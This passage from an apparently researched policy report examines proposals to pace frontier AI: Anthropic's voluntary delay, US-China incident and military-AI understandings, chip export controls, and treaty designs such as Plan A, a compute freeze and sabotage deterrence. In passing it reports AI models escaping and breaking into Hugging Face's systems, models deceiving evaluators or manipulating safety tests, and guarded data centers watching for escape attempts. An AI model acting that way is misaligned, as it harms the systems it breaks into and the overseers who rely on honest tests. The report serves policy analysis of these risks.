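Tech Trenches criticizes the voluntary measures because Anthropic alone decides what they require. Anthropic chose the original date for pretraining and will judge when its safeguards are good enough. It also decides what counts as safety research, which is exempt from the 14-day wait, and what counts as capabilities research. Outside evaluators could weaken this criticism if they had the access that Amodei describes and were free to publish what they found.

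Other critics consider the proposals far too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The two sides disagree most about whether anyone can build such systems safely. Amodei thinks they can, and says that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

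In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports much of the proposed legislation but doubts the strategy behind it. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic also encourages rivals to race to superintelligence by staying at the frontier to lead a "race to the top", and that even its own precautions are inadequate. The essay also argues that a company could do just as much to spread good practices from second place.

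The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organized a harsher statement on November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signers included both safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster, so they cannot all have wanted the same remedy. In his second essay, Amodei defends the company's record, saying it has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. One example is Mythos, which Anthropic held back from February to June. Amodei estimated that this probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

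If that estimate is right, it also supports the opposite complaint, that restraint by one company lets others take the lead. Amodei proposes restricting China's access to advanced chips and protecting American models from theft and copying, so that the United States can slow down without losing its lead to foreign rivals. These measures might protect that lead, but they would make China less willing to join the global agreement that is Amodei's third step. They would also not constrain Google, which can buy the same chips as Anthropic and has not announced a delay of its own.

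## What the United States and China have said and done about limits

The global agreement that Amodei proposes as a third step would depend above all on the United States and China. Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They agreed to discuss AI and to warn each other about accidents, but neither accepted a limit on how capable his country's systems may become.

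### What they agreed in Washington

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng arranged to meet in New York the weekend before the September summit. Bessent wanted "guardrails" to keep powerful models away from hostile non-state groups, according to The Korea Times' *US Treasury's Bessent to discuss AI, rare earths with China's He* (2026). The United States also proposed that the two countries notify each other of certain AI incidents that affect national security.

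At the summit, Trump and Xi approved a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "communication channel" for AI incidents. The White House statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), closely matches the Chinese one in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The main differences are that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where China wrote "AI", and promised the next exchange "by" November rather than "in" November. AI was seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list.

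The Greek technology outlet InfoCom (2026) notes that the two governments did not announce when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other.

A working channel could still avert a dangerous mistake. If an American model escaped and broke into Chinese systems, as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's, China might think the US government had ordered the attack. A prompt warning could prevent retaliation. But a government could use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident, so the country receiving the warning would want evidence.

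Bessent also expected the dialogue to cover methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Talks on testing could matter more for a cap than the incident channel, because two rivals that test models differently would have trouble agreeing on whether one had crossed the limit.

### The understanding on military AI

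Trump and Xi met again on November 19. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

The Chinese account was vaguer. Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. Both governments had published the same commitments in September, but the military commitment rests on an American official's description.

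Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. It could require a commander to confirm every strike, or only require someone to approve an operation before AI carries it out.

The idea also predates Trump's second term. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Antena 3's *Xi Jinping i-a spus lui Biden că este „gata să lucreze*. If Bessent's account is accurate, the new understanding covers many more military decisions.

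But the agreement covers only how armed forces use AI, so either country could train a system of any capability and still comply. Both governments probably wanted human commanders to stay in charge anyway, which would make the agreement shallow in Downs and colleagues' terms.

On November 20, Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details about the guardrails or when the two countries would negotiate them.

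| Subject | What the governments announced | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Talks on AI's risks and benefits | Whether the talks will ever consider limits |
| Incident channel | A direct line for reporting AI incidents | Start date, which incidents count, what to disclose |
| Military AI | Human involvement in major operations, by the American account | What counts as involvement, and how to check it |
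| "Joint guardrails" | An intention to create them, by Trump's account | Everything else |

### Why Washington says it will not slow down

Trump had dismissed warnings of AI catastrophe as a "hoax" (DNA India, *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*). Before the Washington summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China did too (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Afterward, he said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was at least a year ahead and meant to stay there. In November, he gave his basic reason as "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026).

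Bessent's argument is more defensive. He says attackers are using dangerous Chinese models, and that the best protection is for American companies to stay at the frontier. He told Congress in September that the companies should decide whether to slow down, but should be liable for harm they cause. The administration has relied on a voluntary accord with the companies, and the signatories have now promised to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026).

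If Trump believes that the winner takes everything and the danger is a hoax, no amount of verification would make a cap attractive to him. His later remarks were less absolute. He said of superintelligence that "it may be too super", and told Fox News that he was open to reasonable regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value." A strict cap would probably do that, because investors value companies such as OpenAI largely for the more capable systems they expect these companies to build.

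It is hard to tell what changed Trump's tone. He announced the guardrails after midterm elections in which voters of both parties had opposed unlimited data-center growth, and while technology outages were putting pressure on his administration. American officials had also been discussing guardrails before he endorsed them. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in September that the talks were continuing even as Trump publicly rejected the idea. A president's public refusal may therefore be a poor guide to what officials would negotiate.

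### What Beijing objects to

In China, opponents of a slowdown argue that it would lock in American dominance. The government has been less direct. When Reuters asked China's foreign ministry on September 14 about Amodei's proposal and the claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American security, a spokesman replied that threat narratives and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, interprets this as a response to how Amodei framed the issue rather than a position on any particular way of pacing AI.

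The charge has some merit against Amodei's plan, which pairs a slowdown with measures to protect the American lead. Zhao expects Beijing to judge any such plan by its competitive effects as well as its safety benefits. The charge is weaker against a cap set above the capabilities either country has reached, because that cap would stop the United States first.

Chinese officials share some of the fears behind the proposal. A technical committee's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 lists risks such as models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. It recommends that developers check safety during training, but it is only guidance.

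China's binding rules apply mainly to companies that offer AI services to the public, so a developer that trained a powerful system only for internal use might escape much of the oversight. A cap on capabilities would have to cover that developer too, and China would need new rules to enforce one at home. Regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that serve the public, but no independent evaluator has a right to work inside these companies while they develop a model. US law does not require Amodei's embedded evaluators either.

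Open-weight models also make limits harder to enforce, because anyone can download their trained parameters and the developers cannot recall the copies. If a Chinese company released such a model just before a cap took effect, people could keep modifying it in countries outside the treaty.

Zhao thinks the two governments could most easily cooperate on incident warnings, uncontrollable AI agents and misuse by criminals or terrorists. None of these requires either country to weaken its position in the race.

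### Export controls as moves in the race

While they were arranging talks, both governments tightened control of their technology. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in other countries that Chinese companies use by renting computing power. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under license is the H200, which Bessent calls second-tier. Trump has since said he wants to sell China only "older chips" and could accept selling none.

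These rules slow only one competitor, so China has reason to see them as an attempt to win. Its foreign and commerce ministries objected to the November rule. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China also has leverage through its exports of minerals such as gallium and germanium. It had suspended a ban on exporting them to the United States, but only until late November.

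In October, China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through apps and websites. It would exempt technology that is already public. The ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

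Both countries could use their controls in bargaining. The United States could offer licenses for better chips in return for inspections of the data centers that receive them, and China could offer steady supplies of minerals. Some treaty designs would also use trade pressure to bring in countries that refuse to join. A government can give up a restriction more easily than something it values for its own sake, which may be one reason to impose the restriction first.

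Such an offer is credible only if the other side expects it to last. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favored selling chips to China, Bessent has been more hawkish, and Trump has acknowledged both views. China might hesitate to accept permanent inspections in exchange for licenses that a future American official could revoke.

Export licensing could also help with monitoring. To enforce the rule on rented computing power, American officials will need to know which data centers serve Chinese companies and how many advanced chips those centers have. Inspectors under a compute cap would need much the same information. China's proposed system could give its government a better record of which companies hold restricted technology.

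But strict controls may eventually make monitoring harder. Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s as they try to develop their own supply, though he thinks they are "probably many years behind." Trump also says that if the United States does not sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves." American records would not show where Chinese-made chips went. Koopmanschap and Barten's plan to track new chips from the factory would then require access to Chinese factories, which China would be less likely to grant after years of restrictions.

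The controls have not stopped diplomacy so far. Xi received Trump warmly three days after the November rule, perhaps because he hoped to prevent further controls. The two governments can therefore negotiate while competing, but they were negotiating about trade and general principles, and an agreement on intrusive inspections would require much more trust.

### How far behind China is

In September, Trump said the American lead was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and added that some people say two years, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The estimates by Finke and by Scher and colleagues are much lower, at six or seven months. Bessent's "many years" refers to chips. A country can be far behind in making chips and still have good models, because its developers can buy or rent foreign chips and learn from foreign models. The FBI has accused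 Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, of maliciously copying Anthropic's technology.

People also disagree about whether China is racing toward the same goal. Trump and Bessent describe a single race for AI supremacy, and Dodge and Hochberg expect China to use an agreement to overtake the United States. Zhao gives more weight to commercial pressures. Investors may push publicly listed Chinese developers such as Zhipu and MiniMax to release products quickly, while a shortage of money for computing may make them postpone training. These pressures help explain what companies do, but they don't rule out a secret state project.

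The size of the gap affects how much the leader would want a cap. The payoffs in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* can show this, with *W* as what a safe victory gains the winner and costs the loser, and *D* as the harm from a catastrophe. If the leader has a chance *w* of winning and *p* is the risk of catastrophe, an open race is worth

(1 − *p*)(2*w* − 1)*W* − *pD*

to the leader. It prefers a mutual pause, worth 0, when this is below zero. The table shows how high the risk must be.

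| Leader's chance of winning | Risk needed if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good | Risk needed if catastrophe is 9 times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Any | Any |
| 65% | 23% | 3% |
| 80% | 38% | 6% |
| 95% | 47% | 9% |

A leader confident of winning therefore needs to be much more afraid before it wants a cap. The follower prefers a mutual pause to an open race at any level of risk, because it expects to lose. But it might still cheat, as the laggard does in Roussel and colleagues' "Subversion" case.

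If Trump overestimates the American lead, he will underestimate the value of an agreement. A narrower gap could make the United States more willing to sign. But it would also shorten the time to respond to a violation, so the two countries might be ready to agree only once a cap was harder to enforce.

A long lead also gives a country more time to slow down before its rival catches up. In Gan's example, the follower takes twice its original lag to catch up with a leader that stops alone. At that rate, China would need about 14 months to close a seven-month gap, and two to three years to close the one that Trump describes. His estimate therefore implies that the United States could pause for a substantial time before China caught up, even without Chinese cooperation. He draws the opposite conclusion because he values the lead itself, and Bessent values it as a defense against cyberattacks.

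Even if both countries wanted some limit, the United States would probably prefer a freeze on capabilities, which would preserve its lead in models. China would probably prefer a compute cap low enough for both countries to reach, which would largely cancel the American advantage in chips and leave the two to compete on algorithms.

Trump's objection to sharing technology suggests another obstacle. He said in September that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He was not talking about inspections, but the same reasoning would apply, because inspectors could learn more from the leader's models than from the follower's.

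### Appeals from other governments

On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, The Next Web reported. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

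Guterres appealed for a UN framework two weeks later and also called for independent oversight. The United States and China can each veto UN Security Council action, so such a framework could restrain them only if they agreed to it.

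## Treaty designs meant to withstand competition, and their critics

The two most detailed designs for a treaty between the United States and China would handle competition in opposite ways. The draft by Scher and colleagues would stop AI from advancing until people can build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. Plan A, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, would let both countries keep advancing AI up to a limit they raise together. Other proposals rely more on threats, such as sabotage or trade restrictions, than on treaty rules.

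### A freeze that covers research

Scher and colleagues propose different rules for different amounts of compute:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with approved techniques, and with written consent from both American and Chinese inspectors on site |
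| Training below 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| Running a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Only in a declared facility that inspectors monitor |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need two years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP cap, so small unmonitored clusters pose little danger at today's efficiency.

Larger hidden clusters would be much more dangerous. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. By their figures, 100,000 of these chips could reach the cap in under three hours, and 100 could reach it in about four months. Each party would have 120 days to declare its clusters and move them into monitored facilities. Inspectors could probably find an undeclared cluster of 10,000 chips easily, but might struggle to find one of fewer than 100.

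The draft's research ban would keep the cap from loosening as algorithms improve. It would cover better training methods, techniques for training across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. To detect violations, the United States and China would interview people who used to do the banned work, place auditors in high-risk organizations, and offer asylum to whistleblowers. A few researchers developing a new kind of AI on ordinary computers could still escape notice.

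Events have weakened one of the draft's assumptions. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing models could contribute little to building superintelligence, so inspectors could let companies keep running them. By September 2026, Amodei was attributing the recent acceleration in AI mainly to systems that help build their successors. A treaty signed now would probably have to monitor what existing models do as well as which new ones companies train. Scher and colleagues had wanted to act early partly to avoid this more invasive monitoring.

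### Two members with a veto each

An executive council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the treaty, and both countries would have to agree to any action. Scher and colleagues argue that this protects the limits, because neither country could raise the cap alone. But either could also block a cut needed to keep up with better algorithms. The treaty's director could lower a threshold in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

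The veto applies to surprise inspections too. If American officials suspected a secret data center in China, they would need China's consent to inspect it. The Soviet Union had a similar veto over complaints under the Biological Weapons Convention.

Scher and colleagues rely partly on national intelligence services, which don't need anyone's permission. Their draft treaty also lets a party with credible evidence of a serious violation take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centers. Other parties would promise not to retaliate. The council would review the action afterward, but the country that took it might hold one of the council's two votes.

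Countries outside the treaty could not normally buy AI chips or chipmaking equipment from members, and they would face the same Protective Actions if they tried to build superintelligence. Members could keep using their chips under supervision, which is the main practical reward for joining. To leave, a member would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable all its large chip clusters.

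A government that left a treaty in order to race would be unlikely to disarm itself first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that penalties did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each power permanently shut down the other's chips. These might deter withdrawal, but they would also let a rival cripple a country's computing industry during a crisis.

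The treaty would have no end date. The parties might lift its limits after years of successful research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Scher and colleagues also suggest requiring strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to develop more advanced AI. Either major power could veto lifting the limits, even if the other thought these conditions had been met.

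Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. They think leaders who understood even a 10% risk of extinction would act, and they suggest reaching the full treaty in stages. Governments would first issue declarations and set up secure communication, then notify each other of large training runs, and only later accept limits. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September resembles one of the early steps. But they also want countries to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, and companies will keep developing more capable models while diplomats build trust.

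### Advancing together under Plan A

The AI Futures Project thinks people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its scenario describes how they could use the delay. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario but is not a listed author, explains the agreement in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China would take three steps:

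1. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make.
2. They find existing chips by looking for large data centers and tracing sales records.
3. They move these chips to licensed "whitesites", data centers that auditors from the other country can inspect.

The project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. Equipment to monitor what the chips do would take another year or two to develop. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarize the plan, estimate that the hardware would initially cost less than $10 billion and would add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data center.

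Companies would keep training and selling models from the whitesites. Both countries would raise the limit on capabilities at the same time and by the same amount, and people everywhere could use the new models. Nobody would gain much of a lead from a higher limit, so rivals would have less reason to push for one.

In the mid-2030s, the two countries would pause AI development at about the level of the most brilliant humans. Without assuming that these systems were trustworthy, they would have them work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centers, while people and other AI systems watched for escape attempts. Around 2040, if governments had become very confident in the systems, they would give the systems the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons and leave ordinary policy to people. Work on superintelligence could then resume, although Alexander would wait until 2100 if the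 trusted systems advised it.

Rivals with equally capable AI could still compete in how they used it. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, Alexander notes, America would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years. Plan A would confine the fastest growth to special economic zones that all the parties monitor. A treaty about chips would therefore expand to cover factories and laboratories, and the parties would have many more rules to dispute.

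### What a hidden project could achieve

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger of hidden chips depends on their absolute number. Under a freeze, a cheater that passes the cap takes the lead. Under Plan A, a hidden project has to catch up with permitted models that keep improving, so its share of the world's chips matters more than the number it has. That share shrinks as new chips go to whitesites.

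In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has computing power equal to 500,000 H100s. The world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029, with roughly half devoted to AI research, so the covert project has about 1/200 as much compute as the open research. Alexander reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

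That estimate depends heavily on how much algorithms improve. The table shows how long the hidden project would need to make up a 200-fold shortage of compute if the ceiling stayed fixed, as it does during the pause, and the project obtained every improvement in efficiency.

| Efficiency gain per year | Time to reach the ceiling |
|---|---|
| 1.5× | 13 years |
| 3× | 4.8 years |
| 6× | 3.0 years |
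| 10× | 2.3 years |

At the threefold rate Scher and colleagues use, the project would reach the ceiling in about the time Plan A allows for its pause. It would need more time after that to build something decisive, but the safety margin would be much less than a decade.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A is meant to slow algorithmic progress, so that most improvement comes from adding chips, which auditors can count. This is partly because new algorithms could leak to a covert project. But the plan also requires companies to publish their research ideas so that the public can judge the risks.

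A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought these aims conflicted. The reader argued that AI has advanced largely because researchers share discoveries, so a treaty should restrict sharing and place Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories. The project replied that such secrecy would make it harder to assess whether AI systems were safe, though it was open to stricter rules if governments wanted them. Another commenter pointed out that officials in each other's laboratories would learn about any extremely efficient algorithm, which both governments could then use in secret.

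Both openness and shared secrecy leave some risk from hidden projects, because open research helps all of them and shared secrets help the two governments best able to run one. Plan A's growing stock of chips would also make a sudden breakthrough more dangerous, because anyone who openly broke the agreement could apply the new algorithm at enormous scale. The Plan A project is seriously considering a variant that restricts the supply of chips and lets algorithms improve more freely. One supporter thinks this variant could gain 15 to 30 years in many circumstances. The project also offers Plan S, a much longer halt, for governments willing to go further.

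### Shared fear and a shared bargain

Even perfect monitoring would not give both countries a reason to sign, because two governments can both fear AI without both gaining from the same agreement. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review of Plan A, predicts that trying to carry out the plan would not achieve its authors' goals.

The payoffs used earlier to compare an open race with a mutual pause show how this can happen. Suppose that a safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and −1 to the loser, that a race has a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that the United States has an 80% chance of winning, which restrictions on trade with China could raise to 95%.

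| Situation | US, if catastrophe is as bad as losing | China, same belief | US, if catastrophe is 9 times as bad | China, same belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pause | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open race | 0.44 | −0.64 | −0.36 | −1.44 |
| Race after trade restrictions | 0.71 | −0.91 | −0.09 | −1.71 |

If catastrophe is only as bad as losing the race, an equal pause benefits China but not the United States. Avoiding the race still makes the two countries better off in total, so China could in principle offer enough concessions to persuade the United States to join. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as losing, both countries gain without concessions.

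Alexander thinks China would accept Plan A partly because it is behind and would prefer an enforced tie to losing. In their National Institute for Public Policy paper, Dodge and Hochberg also think China favors AI arms control partly because it is behind, but they treat this as a reason for the United States to refuse.

Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring China into a mutual deal. AI chips are an obvious product to restrict, because China still depends partly on foreign suppliers.

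In the table, restrictions make a race worse for China, so threatening to impose them gives China more reason to sign. But they also make a race more attractive to the United States, and an American government with little fear of catastrophe might impose them and never offer an equal deal. Goldstein and Salib's strategy therefore works best with a government that wants a treaty and can convince China that it would lift the pressure afterward. The table leaves out the damage a trade conflict would do to both economies.

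Chatham House, a British policy institute, considers enforceable agreements politically untenable at present for both the United States and China. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them itself, so it sees no reason to accept international limits. China cannot accept outside access to confidential models and training methods. Monitoring equipment that reveals only how chips are being used might reduce China's concern, but pressure on China would not reduce American reluctance.

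Plan A's scenario avoids that difficulty by assuming that the American government makes only wise choices, while other countries follow their own interests. The AI Futures Project calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. Alexander argues in its defense that governments often change course in a crisis and then adopt whatever plausible plan is ready. This is a good reason to work out the details now, but it gives little indication of how likely a president is to use them.

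### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals might restrain each other without signing an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a term modeled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to dominate the world through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. The rivals could start with spying and covert cyberattacks, then attack the project's power supply, and finally bomb its data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat of sabotage already exists, because large AI projects are easy to damage.

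This approach does not require a rival to join or stay, and it has no written limit to amend. But each state has to decide for itself how much progress by a rival is intolerable. A rival could advance in small steps, none alarming enough to justify an attack. Deterrence also works poorly against a project that nobody can see, such as a small team developing better algorithms.

Attacking a rival by mistake could be disastrous. Suppose a rival starts a secret breakout in 2% of years, and intelligence agencies detect 90% of these attempts but also raise a false alarm in 5% of the other years. About 27% of their alarms would be real, so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually be attacking a rival that had not started a breakout.

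Hendrycks and colleagues want to limit escalation by making the sequence of responses clear in advance, building data centers far from cities, and giving rivals more information about AI projects. Starting with covert sabotage would also make an early mistake less deadly. However, the victim could not be sure the attacker would stop there, and might mistake an accident for sabotage.

Inspections would let an innocent government disprove an accusation. Scher and colleagues' treaty combines inspections with the threat of force, and it requires an attacker to explain publicly which activities it is targeting and when it will stop. The precedents they cite are a cyberattack that damaged Iranian centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in 2025. An attack on China or the United States could escalate much further, because both have nuclear weapons and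 neither Iran nor Iraq had them.

### A pact between governments that distrust each other

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a more limited agreement. Washington and Beijing would agree on warning signs of danger and on which work to slow or pause if AI capabilities were outrunning safeguards, rather than negotiate a permanent speed limit. The signs could include AI doing much more of the research on AI, increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, or an unusual rise in chip use. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants to make cheating risky and expensive enough that it is not worthwhile.

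*The Pope and Anthropic agree* (Wagman, 2026) recommends a system for AI similar to that of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Panels of public and private experts would review both countries and companies. Those that complied would gain access to markets, while the rest would face rising costs. Wagman, who used to chair FATF's risk group, says the financial standards changed behavior on a large scale without decades of treaty ratification because a wide coalition made evasion costly.

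Exclusion from markets is a strong threat against a small country, but few governments could bear the consequences of using it against the United States or China. Wagman considers an understanding between the two essential, and wants a broader group such as the G20 to add pressure. That group could increase the penalties for cheating, though perhaps not enough to outweigh the value of a decisive lead in AI.

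Rivals who wanted to loosen this agreement would contest its warning signs. Even if they had agreed that AI speeding up AI research was a sign of danger, they could still dispute how much acceleration was too much. Anthropic had similar trouble with ambiguous tests under its own policy. A numerical trigger would leave less to argue about, but companies could then work around the measurement.

### Enforcing a treaty inside China

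Most of these designs treat each country as a single actor, but Chinese companies and officials have their own interests. One red-teaming exercise, a deliberate search for weaknesses, examined how *A Narrow Path*, a treaty proposal from the advocacy group ControlAI, would work in China. The proposal includes a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models, a ban on AI that improves other AI, and licenses for models above a certain size. Independent national regulators would enforce these rules and could shut down training runs or dissolve companies.

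The exercise found four weak points:

- **National regulators.** Chinese regulators answer to political leaders and might overlook violations by a favored company. They could begin by underreporting a single training run and gradually tolerate more.
- **Local officials.** A city or province might protect an AI company that brought it growth and prestige. During a campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong underreported emissions and disabled monitors. This changed only when the central government sent its own inspectors.
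- **Companies.** A developer could train several models below the licensing threshold, some of them on chips from the gray market, and then merge them into a more capable one.
- **The national government.** China has more reason to comply while it needs foreign chips and markets. Once it can make enough advanced chips itself, leaving the treaty will cost it less.

China's civil nuclear industry offers a partial solution. Its regulators are not independent of the Communist Party, but the International Atomic Energy Agency works with them and inspects facilities. An AI treaty could likewise require regulators to be competent and open to inspection without requiring political independence, which China will not grant. Central inspection teams could check on local officials, and foreign experts could observe local practice while providing training and equipment. The Party committees inside companies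 might also help if national leaders wanted the treaty to work.

These measures depend on that last condition. A stronger central government can stop a province from hiding a data center, but it can also hide its own more effectively. *A Narrow Path* considers cheating by governments only in a later phase, but the exercise recommends addressing it from the start with trade penalties, access to advanced chips and a share in the benefits of safe AI. Several of these incentives would weaken as China's chip industry grew. Trade pressure might therefore persuade China to sign, but the treaty would last only if its terms still suited China after that pressure faded.
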